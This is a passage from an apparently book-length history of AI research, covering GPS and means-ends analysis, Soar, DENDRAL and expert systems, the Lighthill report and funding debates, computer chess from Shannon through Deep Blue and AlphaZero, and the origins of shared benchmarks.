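Ruiz and Newell describe a strategy for the Tower of Hanoi that has only two rules: never move the same disk twice in a row, and never return a disk to the peg it most recently came from. If disk 1 goes to the right peg first, these rules leave only one legal move at every later step and produce exactly the seven moves in the table. A player could follow them without setting any goals, so the moves alone do not show whether a player was reducing differences.

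To find out which steps people took to solve a problem, Newell and Simon asked them to say whatever came to mind as they worked. They then compared the transcript, called a thinking-aloud protocol, with the list of goals that GPS produced on the same problem.

In an example Newell and Simon published in 1961, an engineering student had to turn one string of symbols into another using twelve rewriting rules. The student did not know that this was a logic problem. The first string meant "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)", and the second contained P and Q but no R.

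The student and the program began in much the same way. Both looked for a way to remove R and considered a rule that keeps only one half of an "and" statement, but rejected it because it would also have removed P or Q. Both then chose a rule that could combine the two Rs into one, found that it required "or" where the string had "implies", and turned to another rule that would change "implies" to "or".

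But the student dealt with both halves of the string at once, while GPS took them one at a time. A larger discrepancy came a few steps later, when one of the Rs had the wrong sign. GPS fixed it by applying the last rule again, in the opposite direction. The student instead decided that using the rule on both halves had been a mistake, and went back to correct that step. Both the student and GPS ended up with the same string, but Newell and Simon acknowledged that nothing in GPS corresponded to the student's second thoughts.

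This is good evidence that people sometimes use means-ends analysis. It is weaker evidence that GPS was a complete theory of how they solve problems, since it comes from one student's attempt at one problem, and Newell and Simon had designed the program with similar transcripts in mind. Still, they judged progress by how closely the program's steps matched a person's, as well as by whether it found solutions. A program that solved the problem in half the steps would have been less useful for explaining how the student did it, even though it was a better problem solver.

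### Who sets up the problem?

Before GPS could begin work on the Tower of Hanoi, a person had to describe the puzzle in a form it could use. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed what the program required:

- a description of the solution, or a test for recognising it;
- terms for describing the states;
- the operators and their conditions;
- the differences, with tests for detecting them;
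- a table connecting each difference to operators that might reduce it.

Someone therefore has to decide that the positions of the disks matter and their colours don't, and that the program should deal with the largest disk first. The order matters a great deal, because if the program had started with disk 1, it would have put it on the right peg and then had to take it off again before disk 3 could move. Critics argued that the real problem solving happens when a person structures the problem, before a program like GPS starts.

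Newell and Simon had already replied that, if this were true, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem for anyone. Someone who had learned how the Tower of Hanoi works, for example, would have nothing left to solve when given a new arrangement of disks. This reply shows that a problem can still be hard after someone has set it up, but not that setting it up is the easier part. Simon conceded there was merit in the claim that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterwards.

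Simon argued mainly that the line between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague. A well-structured problem, in his sense, must have a mechanical test for the answer. Among other things, the solver must also be able to represent everything relevant in advance and must need only a practicable amount of computation. Even chess fails this standard, because nobody can calculate the best move in most positions, although the rules are exact. A player relies on rough estimates and revises them when the opponent does something unexpected. Simon concluded that most problems we meet in the world are ill structured and become well structured only when someone prepares them for a problem solver.

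He then considered an architect designing a house. At the start, the architect has no definite test of a good design and no complete list of possible materials, which might include ice or camel hides. Working on the task, the architect recalls that a house needs a floor plan and a structure, that the structure needs utilities, and that the utilities include heating. Thinking about heating leads the architect to consider a target temperature, the coldest weather to expect, and how fast the walls lose heat. By then, the architect has a fairly well-structured problem, even though the design as a whole is still ill structured.

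Simon thought that a machine could work in the same way if it combined something like GPS with a large memory. GPS would work on the current problem, while a second mechanism recognised features of the situation and retrieved relevant facts, requirements and goals from memory. These would change the problem space as the work went on. He compared this to how the British navy designed a battleship, with some fourteen departments involved in the final arrangements. Each department could treat its own part as a fairly well-structured problem, and the memory was spread among the experts. The weakness is that early decisions may conflict with later ones. The navy held conferences to resolve these conflicts, but an architect may never notice them.

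This answers the claim that a problem solver needs a complete problem before it can start. It doesn't explain where the memory comes from. Somebody or something has to learn that houses need heating and that heating depends on the walls. Simon admitted that researchers had little experience of building such large memories, and he left perception out of his discussion. But he and John Hayes had written a program that read puzzle instructions in English and turned them into input for a system like GPS. It did some of the work that critics had attributed to people, though only for relatively simple problems. Simon saw no reason to think that harder ones would require entirely new mechanisms. Meanwhile, the builders of DENDRAL, a program for chemists, were showing how much a machine could do with knowledge taken from experts.

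Simon also described a habit that gives the drift claim some support. He wrote that AI researchers normally considered only idealised problems and left how to arrive at them to informal discussion, outside their theories and programs. He thought this strategy was defensible and common in many fields. But a field that works this way studies only part of what a thinking system has to do, even if its members are interested in the whole.

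### Newell's case for one complete system

Newell had a related worry about psychology. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973), his commentary on the papers at a 1972 symposium at Carnegie Mellon University, he praised the experiments but doubted that they would ever add up to an understanding of the mind.

Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying, such as the difficulty of remembering letters that sound alike, and 24 either-or questions, such as whether people process information serially or in parallel. Researchers seemed to hope that settling enough of these questions, one at a time, would let them work out the whole, as in the game of twenty questions. Newell observed that the questions never seemed to get settled. Researchers had written hundreds of papers to explain how people report what they hear when each ear receives a different series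 of sounds, and after 18 years they were still proposing new explanations.

He thought one reason was that the same person can do the same task by very different methods. He urged psychologists to find out which method each person was using and never to average across methods. If ten pupils each grasp a rule all at once, but at different points in a lesson, their average score will rise smoothly, as if each had learned gradually.

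Another reason was that psychologists studied mechanisms such as short-term memory without specifying what determines which mechanism operates next. Newell called this the control structure. Without it, a researcher can combine the mechanisms in a new way to explain each task. The only model of human control he knew of was a production system, which is a set of rules that each specify an action and the conditions for taking it. One rule might be "if the goal is to move a disk and another disk is on top of it, set a goal to move the one on top".

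Newell suggested three approaches, which researchers could combine. They could build models complete enough to carry out an experimental task. They could choose one complex activity, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could keep their many small tasks but build a single system that read the instructions for each task and performed it. He also suggested having one program take a standard intelligence test.

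Newell wanted a single program that could pass many tests as a way to find out how the system was organised, which separates his aim from the problem-solving framing. If a researcher can adjust a model for every task, success on any one of them is weak evidence about the mind. A design that has to stay the same across fifty tasks is much harder to get right by accident.

In 1973, Newell, one of AI's founders, saw isolated tasks as a danger to psychology more than to AI. He called AI a distinct enterprise, though related to the psychology of thought, and believed that its results were accumulating, because new programs kept doing everything their predecessors had done and more. The two fields still shared people and money. The National Institute of Mental Health and the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency had both supported Simon's work on ill-structured problems.

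Newell spent much of his later career on the idea of a single system, as Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015) recounts. He developed Soar, which he presented as a unified theory of cognition. Soar is a cognitive architecture, a fixed design for a whole mind in which the same memory, reasoning and learning mechanisms serve every task. It stores its long-term knowledge as production rules. When those rules do not settle what to do next, Soar sets a goal of resolving the impasse. It then stores the result as a new rule so that it can act at once if the same situation recurs. GPS had no comparable way of learning from its own work.

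Newell and his colleagues used Soar to model both individuals and groups. People who play the Tower of Hanoi often begin with simple rules about which disk to move and later discover the strategy of clearing a path for the largest disk. Most earlier models of this change assumed that players had to know means-ends analysis already. Ruiz and Newell used Soar to show how a player might discover the strategy after noticing a smaller tower within the stack. Newell and Kathleen Carley also helped to model warehouse workers who had to coordinate as they looked for parts to fill orders. According to Holme and Tsvetkova, the simulated workers had most of the abilities that Carley and Newell thought a social agent needed, but they had no model of one another or of their organisation.

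At the symposium, Newell wondered whether psychologists would find the essential structure of the mind by 1992, when he might retire. He worked on Soar until he died in 1992.

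## DENDRAL and the turn to expert knowledge

In the late 1960s, a group at Stanford University built DENDRAL, a program designed only to help chemists determine how the atoms in a molecule are connected. The group included the philosopher Bruce Buchanan, the Nobel Prize-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg, and Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Herbert Simon. DENDRAL became the main evidence that a machine performs well because of the knowledge people give it about a field, rather than because of a general method like the General Problem Solver's.

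### From a spectrum to a molecule

A chemical formula lists the atoms in a molecule but doesn't show how they connect. For example, four carbon atoms, eight hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom (C₄H₈O) can form 11 structures, even without rings. To tell them apart, a chemist can use a mass spectrometer, which breaks up the molecules with a beam of electrons and records how many fragments there are of each weight. The chemist then has to work out the structure from the resulting mass spectrum, a row of peaks at different weights.

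Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg (1971), in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, describe how DENDRAL did this. A generator listed every structure the atoms could form, except those that chemists consider unstable. A planner used chemists' rules to infer from the spectrum which other structures the generator should leave out. A predictor worked out the spectrum each remaining candidate would produce, and the program ranked the candidates by how well these predictions fitted the real spectrum.

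One of the planner's rules identifies ketones, molecules in which a carbon atom with an oxygen atom attached sits between two other groups. The carbon and oxygen together weigh 28 units. A ketone tends to break on one side of this pair or the other, so the pair can stay attached to either group. The weights of these two possible fragments add up to the weight of the molecule plus 28, because the pair is counted twice. The rule therefore requires two peaks whose weights add up to this total, at least one of them high, and a high peak 28 units below each, produced by the group without the pair.

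The solvent 2-butanone has the formula C₄H₈O and weighs 72. It produces fragments of 43 and 57, which add up to 100, or 28 more than the whole molecule. Subtracting 28, the weight of the carbon-oxygen pair, from each fragment leaves groups that weigh 15 and 29. Since these contain only carbon and hydrogen, one must have one carbon atom and the other two, and there is only one way to attach them to the pair. DENDRAL therefore generated one candidate instead of 11, and it was correct.

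For amino acids, DENDRAL used a cruder method. A cluster of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms weighs 59 units, so if the spectrum had no peak at 59, the program dropped every structure built from that cluster. Feigenbaum and his colleagues derisively called this the "zero-order theory", but it worked fairly well on amino acids.

| Substance | Possible structures | Left after stability rules | Left after using the spectrum | Rank of the right answer |
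|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-butanone | 11 | 11 | 1 | 1st |
| Alanine | 216 | 50 | 3 | 1st |
| 4-nonanone | 1,936 | 1,936 | 4 | 1st |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | Tied for 2nd |

### The case for knowledge over generality

DENDRAL's most general parts were its weakest. The generator produced too many candidates, and the predictor was too slow to test them all. The group tried running the predictor on partly built structures so the program could abandon bad ones early, but this took too long. It also failed because the generator built molecules from the centre outwards, while the theory of mass spectrometry was best at predicting what happens at the ends.

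Specialised rules did much better. For amines, a family of nitrogen-containing molecules, Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that the program ran up to 30,000 times as fast with these rules as with its most general methods. As early as September 1969, Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, in *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*, credited DENDRAL's power largely to the chemical knowledge that guided its search.

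The argument for knowledge over generality has three premises:

1. A method that must work on every problem can use only what all the problems have in common. Each additional fact about a particular problem helps to rule out wrong answers, so a method becomes less powerful as it becomes more general.
2. People, the best general problem solvers we know, are weak outside their specialties. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert at reading mass spectra.
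3. DENDRAL could match the best chemists on some families of molecules, but on most of chemistry, where it had no special rules, it was "a novice, or worse".

The conclusion is that expert performance comes from knowledge of the field. Some researchers went further and proposed that general intelligence is only a collection of specialists with a "big switch" that selects the right one for each problem.

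DENDRAL supports the third premise well, because its designers could compare the same program with and without the special rules. But some of the improvement came from extra data. One amine formula has more than 14 million possible structures. The planner's rules for the mass spectrum left more than a million of them, and the program narrowed these to one only when it also had a second kind of spectrum, which showed how many methyl groups the molecule contained. Also, "general" in these comparisons covered only molecules without rings.

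The second premise is true of what people know at any one time, but a chess master can study chemistry. The big switch leaves out this ability to learn. It also has no position for a problem that nobody expected, such as the hotel employee's burst pipe. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg saw this difficulty and wrote that the most important position on DENDRAL's own switch was perhaps the default, which called the general methods when no specialist was available.

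The group had also begun to automate the production of specialised rules. At first, chemists and programmers had worked out the rules together in a slow series of interviews and trials. The group then wrote a program that deduced rules for several families of compounds, including alcohols and amines, from the general theory of mass spectrometry. The theory was therefore useful for producing specialised rules, even though it worked poorly when applied directly to problems. The new program was useless for molecules with rings. The group suggested that researchers might do better to look for generality in how a system learns and transforms knowledge than in the programs that solve the problems.

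Their argument supports building specialised products, because a chemist who wants to identify a molecule doesn't need a program that can also do unrelated tasks. But it is a poor reason to stop studying general intelligence, since the knowledge still has to be acquired, as with Simon's architect. If expertise matters as much as DENDRAL suggests, the ability to become an expert in a new field is one of the main things a theory of general intelligence has to explain.

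The group continued to work on that question. In June 1971, Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, in *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science*, described Meta-DENDRAL, a program intended to reason from data to generalisations and organise them into a theory. In *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), members of the project wrote that they had sought generality by automating the acquisition of knowledge. The group had also wanted to model scientific reasoning from the start, and complained in 1971 that attention to DENDRAL as an application had obscured this aim. But by 1977 Feigenbaum was making a stronger case for knowledge, writing that programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

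### The Lighthill report

In Britain, DENDRAL became part of a case against general-purpose AI. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey the field as an outsider. He spent about two months on it, and the Council published his survey with replies from other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

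Lighthill approved of advanced automation, which built machines for practical purposes, and of using computers to study the brain and psychology. He objected to the work that was supposed to connect the two fields, which he called "Building Robots". The category included machines that coordinated a camera with a mechanical hand, but also programs for common-sense problem solving and for conversations about blocks on a table.

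Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, the runaway growth of searches that Minsky had wanted to limit in 1961. He expected it to get worse as a program's store of knowledge grew. He thought programs avoided it only when their makers supplied detailed knowledge of the problem, and he gave DENDRAL as an excellent example. He wrote that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever". He expected AI to split up over the next 25 years, as each part formed closer links with the field that used it.

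Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that the disputed work was basic research, meant to discover what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not any animal uses them or any company needs them. This is close to the thinking-system framing. To support his view, Sutherland used an example from Lighthill, who had praised an automatic system that landed aircraft more reliably than pilots did. Sutherland pointed out that a "totally unintelligent" device could guide a plane down a beam, so an engineer could solve the landing problem without learning anything about intelligence.

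Sutherland admitted that nobody knew how to make a program create its own heuristics, but he saw this as a problem for basic research. He was right that Lighthill had given no reason not to study the mechanisms of intelligence. Lighthill, however, was right about how little general-purpose programs could do in 1972. He also reported a widespread view that no highly general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did.

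The report was less independent than it looked. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the Council gave Lighthill initial guidance, and argues that he had believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), saying that the Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. These motives weaken the report as evidence that AI was failing. But Feigenbaum's group, which wanted AI to succeed, had already reached a similar view of general methods.

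### Military money and the winter that may not have happened

In the United States, AI research depended heavily on money from the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). According to Haigh, ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford. It did not hold formal competitions for the money or require specific results.

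On 19 November 1969, Congress passed *Public Law 91-121* (U.S. Congress, 1969). One section, known as the Mansfield amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, barred the Defense Department from using that year's funds for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

The amendment had little immediate effect on ARPA. GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the results in June 1970 in *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research*. The Army, Navy and Air Force had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 basic research projects, including a Navy study of tooth decay. Only 220 of these involved money for that year, totalling $8.8 million, or about 2 per cent of the research budget. ARPA interpreted the law more broadly and disqualified none of its projects.

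Pressure on ARPA's researchers grew during the 1970s as the agency, by then called DARPA, demanded clearer military reasons for its grants. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes George Heilmeier's time as director as the first prominent case of the agency taking a narrow view of what was useful to the military.

Many accounts combine these events into a "first AI winter" from about 1974 to 1980, in which researchers failed to keep their promises and lost their funding. Technology's Stories, for instance, writes that ARPA "sobered up and began to cut AI funding". Haigh doubts that there was a general decline. He looked at the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969,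 and 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also appeared steadily more often in books during the 1970s.

The membership figures are strong evidence that interest in AI kept growing, but they cannot show how much money researchers had or what they worked on. Haigh accepts that the few laboratories that had received large ARPA contracts may have suffered. He suggests that people from those laboratories wrote most of the memoirs and gave most of the keynote speeches, and that this is why histories describe their bad years as if the whole field had shared them.

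### Funding or technical failure?

The order of events suggests that technical failure came first. In a note about the 1971 paper in Stanford's library catalogue, Feigenbaum dates the lesson "knowledge is power" to a talk he gave in 1968, a year before the Mansfield amendment and four years before Lighthill wrote his survey. His group had changed direction because its general methods were too slow, at a time when ARPA's money was still easy to get.

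Funding helps explain why so many other researchers followed, and why they so often built products. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes how Peter Hart, who worked on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, turned to PROSPECTOR when ARPA's money for the robot ran out. PROSPECTOR gave geologists expert advice, and Hart later helped found a company that sold such systems. The failure of general search methods did not force that choice. A researcher who agreed with Feigenbaum about knowledge could also have studied how machines acquire it, as the Meta-DENDRAL project did, but a sponsor who wanted quick results had less reason to fund that work.

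### Expert systems for sale

An expert system is a program that applies the knowledge of human specialists, usually written as rules, to problems in their field. Edward Shortliffe wrote MYCIN, one of the first expert systems after DENDRAL, at Stanford in the early 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections. It had about 600 rules and, according to Defense Media Network, was right on 69 per cent of test cases.

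Researchers then removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the part that reasoned with them. Anyone could fill the resulting program, EMYCIN, with rules from another field. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed an expert, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that had led to it and asked the expert what to change. The reasoning part was fairly general, but people still had to work out the rules for each field and correct them.

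Haigh describes how this became an industry in the 1980s. The computer manufacturer DEC used a system, XCON, to turn customers' orders into detailed plans for building their machines. The first version had 480 rules, and DEC reported that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Such savings are a reasonable measure of a product, but little evidence of whether it could handle anything outside its field. Governments added to the boom. Japan announced an ambitious computing project, Feigenbaum warned that the United States would fall behind without huge public investment in expert systems, and DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983.

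The market collapsed at the end of the decade, mainly because the systems were hard to maintain. Companies had bought them to replace scarce experts, then found that they had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that.

Doug Lenat had meanwhile tried to reach general intelligence by supplying enough knowledge. Starting in 1983, he led Cyc, a project to give a computer the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. He estimated that entering an encyclopedia's worth of it would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading books and newspapers. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules. According to Haigh, Lenat's vision did not materialise, partly because it proved impossible to make so much knowledge consistent.

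## Computer chess, from a model of thought to a contest

Many researchers had chosen chess because playing it well seemed to require thought. But while the builders of DENDRAL and MYCIN were filling their programs with expert knowledge, chess programmers found that their programs could win with surprisingly little of it. In 1997, a machine beat the world champion by examining more than a hundred million positions a second.

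Claude Shannon explained why chess was a good problem for computers in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), five years before he co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal. He pointed out that the moves and the goal are exactly defined, that the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and that its separate squares and pieces suit a digital computer. He also noted that people generally believed skilful play required thinking, so a machine that played well would force us either to admit that machines can think or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". Shannon doubted that chess had any practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with problems such as translation and logical deduction.

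A machine could in principle play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated that a computer checking a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. A lookup table with the right move for every position would need about 10⁴³ entries. A practical program therefore has to look a few moves ahead and then estimate who is winning.

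### Minimax and pruning

Shannon's estimate starts with the values that chess players give the pieces: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. The program subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favors White. It also makes small adjustments for features such as weak pawns.

The program then assumes that White will try to make the score as high as possible and Black will try to make it as low as possible. This method is called minimax. In the following example, adapted from Shannon, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each.

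| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score after Black's best reply | Replies checked with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5, +1, +3 | +1 | 3 |
| B | −7, +4, 0 | −7 | 1 |
| C | +9, −6, +2 | −6 | 2 |

White should play A. Move C could lead to +9, the highest score in the table, but only if Black blunders. To look further ahead, the program scores the positions at the end of each line and works backwards, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's.

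The program doesn't have to check all nine positions. Once it has found that A guarantees White at least +1, it can drop B after the first reply, because Black can already hold White to −7. It can drop C after the second reply for the same reason. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never lowers the score White can guarantee.

Pruning saves the most work when the program checks the best move first in every position. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives a formula for this ideal case. If each position has W moves and the search is D moves deep, counting each side's moves separately, the program has to score 2 × W^(D/2) − 1 positions instead of W^D, when D is even. With 35 moves in each position and a depth of six, that is 85,749 positions instead of about 1.8 billion.

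### Searching as people do

Shannon called a program type A if it examined every move to a fixed depth, and type B if it examined only promising moves and followed them to a sensible stopping point. He expected type A programs to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes at a million a second. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master thinking aloud considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

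Shannon preferred type B, but he was not trying to copy human players. He thought computers should rely on calculation more than a person would, because they were fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns.

Newell, Shaw and Simon did want to copy how people think. Their 1958 chess program had a list of goals, such as controlling the centre of the board, and considered only moves that served one of them. As with the Logic Theorist, they cared how the program reached its answer. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger quotes them describing the work as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". Their paper also contained an early form of pruning, so their attempt to model thought helped make exhaustive search practical.

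Selective programs sometimes discarded the best move. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate two moves later looks terrible at first, so a selective program may reject it at once. A program that examines every move to a sufficient depth will find the checkmate. The programmers of Chess 4.0, the North American computer champion of 1973, had become so dissatisfied with their method of choosing plausible moves that they replaced it with a full search, although that seemed more primitive. Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* quotes them as saying that they "dumped selective searching".

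For Marsland, perhaps the best evidence that deep search could make up for a lack of knowledge was the 1980 world computer championship. Belle, which had special chess hardware, tied for first place with Chaos and then beat it convincingly in a playoff. Chaos was one of the few remaining selective programs. One playoff is not much evidence, but other programmers had reached the same conclusion. The team behind Cray Blitz, the 1983 champion, had started with selective search and dropped it when they got a faster computer. Exhaustive search also improved with each new generation of hardware, even if programmers learned nothing more about chess or thinking.

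In the 1970s, Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University took the other approach with CAPS-II, a program that reasoned about cause and effect to narrow its search. Tournaments awarded points only for results, and Berliner admitted in *Chess as Problem Solving* that the program did not play well. But he reported that it could do some things "that current programs could never be extended to do".

### Deep Blue

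IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in May 1997. It had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed for chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that the machine averaged 126 million positions a second in searches of more than a minute and reached 330 million at its fastest. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts the human rate at two positions a second.

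Deep Blue relied on a good deal of human knowledge as well as "brute force". In three minutes, it could examine every line of play to a depth of about six moves for each side, and it followed forcing sequences much further. Its designers had added these longer searches after a human player, Mike Valvo, looked further ahead than their earlier machine and beat it. Deep Blue also scored positions using about 8,000 features, including king safety and trapped pieces. Campbell and colleagues spent most of the time between their 1996 defeat by Kasparov and the 1997 match improving this scoring, with advice from the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

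The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and compared playing chess without deep thought to flying without flapping one's wings. Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to Deep Blue's 1997 victory. But the newspaper article he cites dates from February 1996, just after Kasparov had won the first match, so Hofstadter had changed his mind before the machine beat the champion. After the 1997 match, McDermott (1997) noted in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that many people were rushing to deny that the machine was intelligent.

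These people had a good reason to change their standard for thinking, as Shannon had foreseen they would, even if they may look like bad losers. Good chess was evidence of thinking only while thinking was the one known way to produce it, and Deep Blue played by examining 126 million positions a second. Kasparov's games are still evidence that he thinks, because no person can examine that many. Deep Blue's victory leaves open whether it was thinking, so we have to look at how the machine worked to find out.

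### Fast fruit flies

In 1965, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod defended the computer time he was using on chess by calling it "the drosophila of artificial intelligence", after the fruit fly used in genetics. John McCarthy liked the comparison, but in a 1989 draft he complained that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science (McCarthy, 1989). After Deep Blue's victory, McCarthy (1997) wrote in *AI as Sport* that if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing, they would have learned some science, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

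McCarthy thought programmers had neglected three abilities that machines would need for harder problems:

- selecting the moves worth examining;
- rejecting a move because a similar one had failed in a similar position;
- dividing a position into parts, such as the two sides of the board, and analysing each before considering how they interact.

Some early programs had the first two, but programmers dropped them because programs won more games by relying on raw computing power. To show why the third matters, McCarthy imagined chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they would divide the position into parts, whereas existing programs would have too many moves to search deeply. He expected the same difficulty in Go, where a position can have up to 361 possible moves.

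His remedy was to hold tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on a standard machine. This was sensible because speed would have done less to make up for poor choices about which moves to examine. Researchers could then have learned more from the winning programs about how to choose what to think about.

Ensmenger explains that computer chess attracted researchers partly because chess already had numerical ratings, written records of past games and a network of tournaments. From 1980, there was also a $100,000 prize for the first program to beat a world champion. Exhaustive search produced steady, measurable progress when AI needed it, especially after the Lighthill report. According to Ensmenger, these rewards drew researchers away from methods that might have worked on other problems, and computer chess produced little fundamental theory.

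He makes a strong case about computer chess but a weaker one about AI as a whole. In the same years, builders of expert systems concentrated on knowledge and had little need for the chess programmers' methods. Marsland also credits computer chess with encouraging the use of search in planning and problem solving.

### AlphaZero and "The Bitter Lesson"

A better argument for the contest came twenty years after Deep Blue. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of a game and taught itself to play. Within 24 hours of training, it was better than any human at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. According to DeepMind (2018), the Google laboratory that built it, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours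 of training on thousands of specialised chips.

AlphaZero uses a neural network, a program with many numbers that are adjusted as it learns from examples. Given a position, the network estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win. A search uses these estimates to decide which sequences of moves to explore. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, then adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the moves the search preferred and the result of the game. The improved network then makes the search more effective in later games.

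In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. AlphaZero returned to the selective search that programmers had given up in the 1970s, but it learned for itself what to select. McCarthy was therefore right that selection would matter in a game like Go. His claim about dividing the board has less support, since nobody programmed AlphaZero to do it, although its network may have learned something similar.

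AlphaZero's learning method was general, but as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, each game needed its own trained network, and a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. A person who takes up Go after chess at least keeps the habit of asking what the opponent will do next.

Chess has since become a test for language models, which were not built specifically to play it. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that the best of more than 50 models tested reasoned less impressively at chess than in other fields. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that an old problem can become informative again when it is given to a machine not built for it.

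Researchers also searched AlphaZero for chess knowledge that people could learn. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) complained that people usually treat AI systems as "problem-solving machines", and wanted to treat AlphaZero as a "learning machine" whose knowledge they could study. They looked in its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans in chess, and kept a pattern only if it contained something missing from human games and another program could learn from it. They then turned these patterns into puzzles for four top grandmasters.

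In one position, most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to begin regrouping on the other side of the board. After studying examples of its choices, all four grandmasters got better at finding such moves. The study was small, and Schut and colleagues compared the players with their earlier performance, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Still, it suggests that looking inside a system built to win can reveal ideas worth studying.

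Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers in games, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly made the same mistake. They built their own knowledge into machines, which helped for a while, and then lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could keep improving as computing power grew. In his view, the chess researchers whom Deep Blue disappointed had backed the wrong approach.

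Deep Blue is a weak example for Sutton's argument because its designers put so much work into its 8,000 features. AlphaZero supports his argument much better, since it had no such features and still played better than the programs that did. Sutton also cared how a machine works. He wanted machines that can "discover like we can" and objected to filling them with what people have already discovered. His view of how to build a thinking system conflicts with McCarthy's mainly over whether researchers should design mechanisms such as dividing the board or let the machine find them.

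Chess can't settle that disagreement for less well-defined problems. AlphaZero could learn from millions of games against itself because the rules always determined who had won. Simon's architect would have no such rule for choosing the best house, even after designing a million of them.

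## Shared benchmarks, from speech recognition to ImageNet

Chess had exact rules, ratings and tournaments long before anyone programmed a computer to play it. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation had nothing comparable, and in the 1960s they struggled to show sceptical funders that their systems were improving. In the 1980s, DARPA dealt with the problem by running contests on shared data. Over the next two decades, this became the normal way to do AI research.

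### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had supervised the team that developed the transistor. He chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee whose 1966 report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969, he attacked speech recognition in a letter to a scientific journal. Liberman (2010) wrote in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a leading speech researcher, that the letter did even more damage than the report.

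Pierce compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. His complaint about method was more useful. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment" because the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything reliable from it.

Pierce also believed that a machine could type out ordinary speech only if it had the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker. In effect, he was arguing that researchers would have to build a thinking system before they could solve speech recognition. His committee recommended basic research in computational linguistics. Pierce was wrong about the order, since speech recognition became useful in many products before anyone had built such a thinking system.

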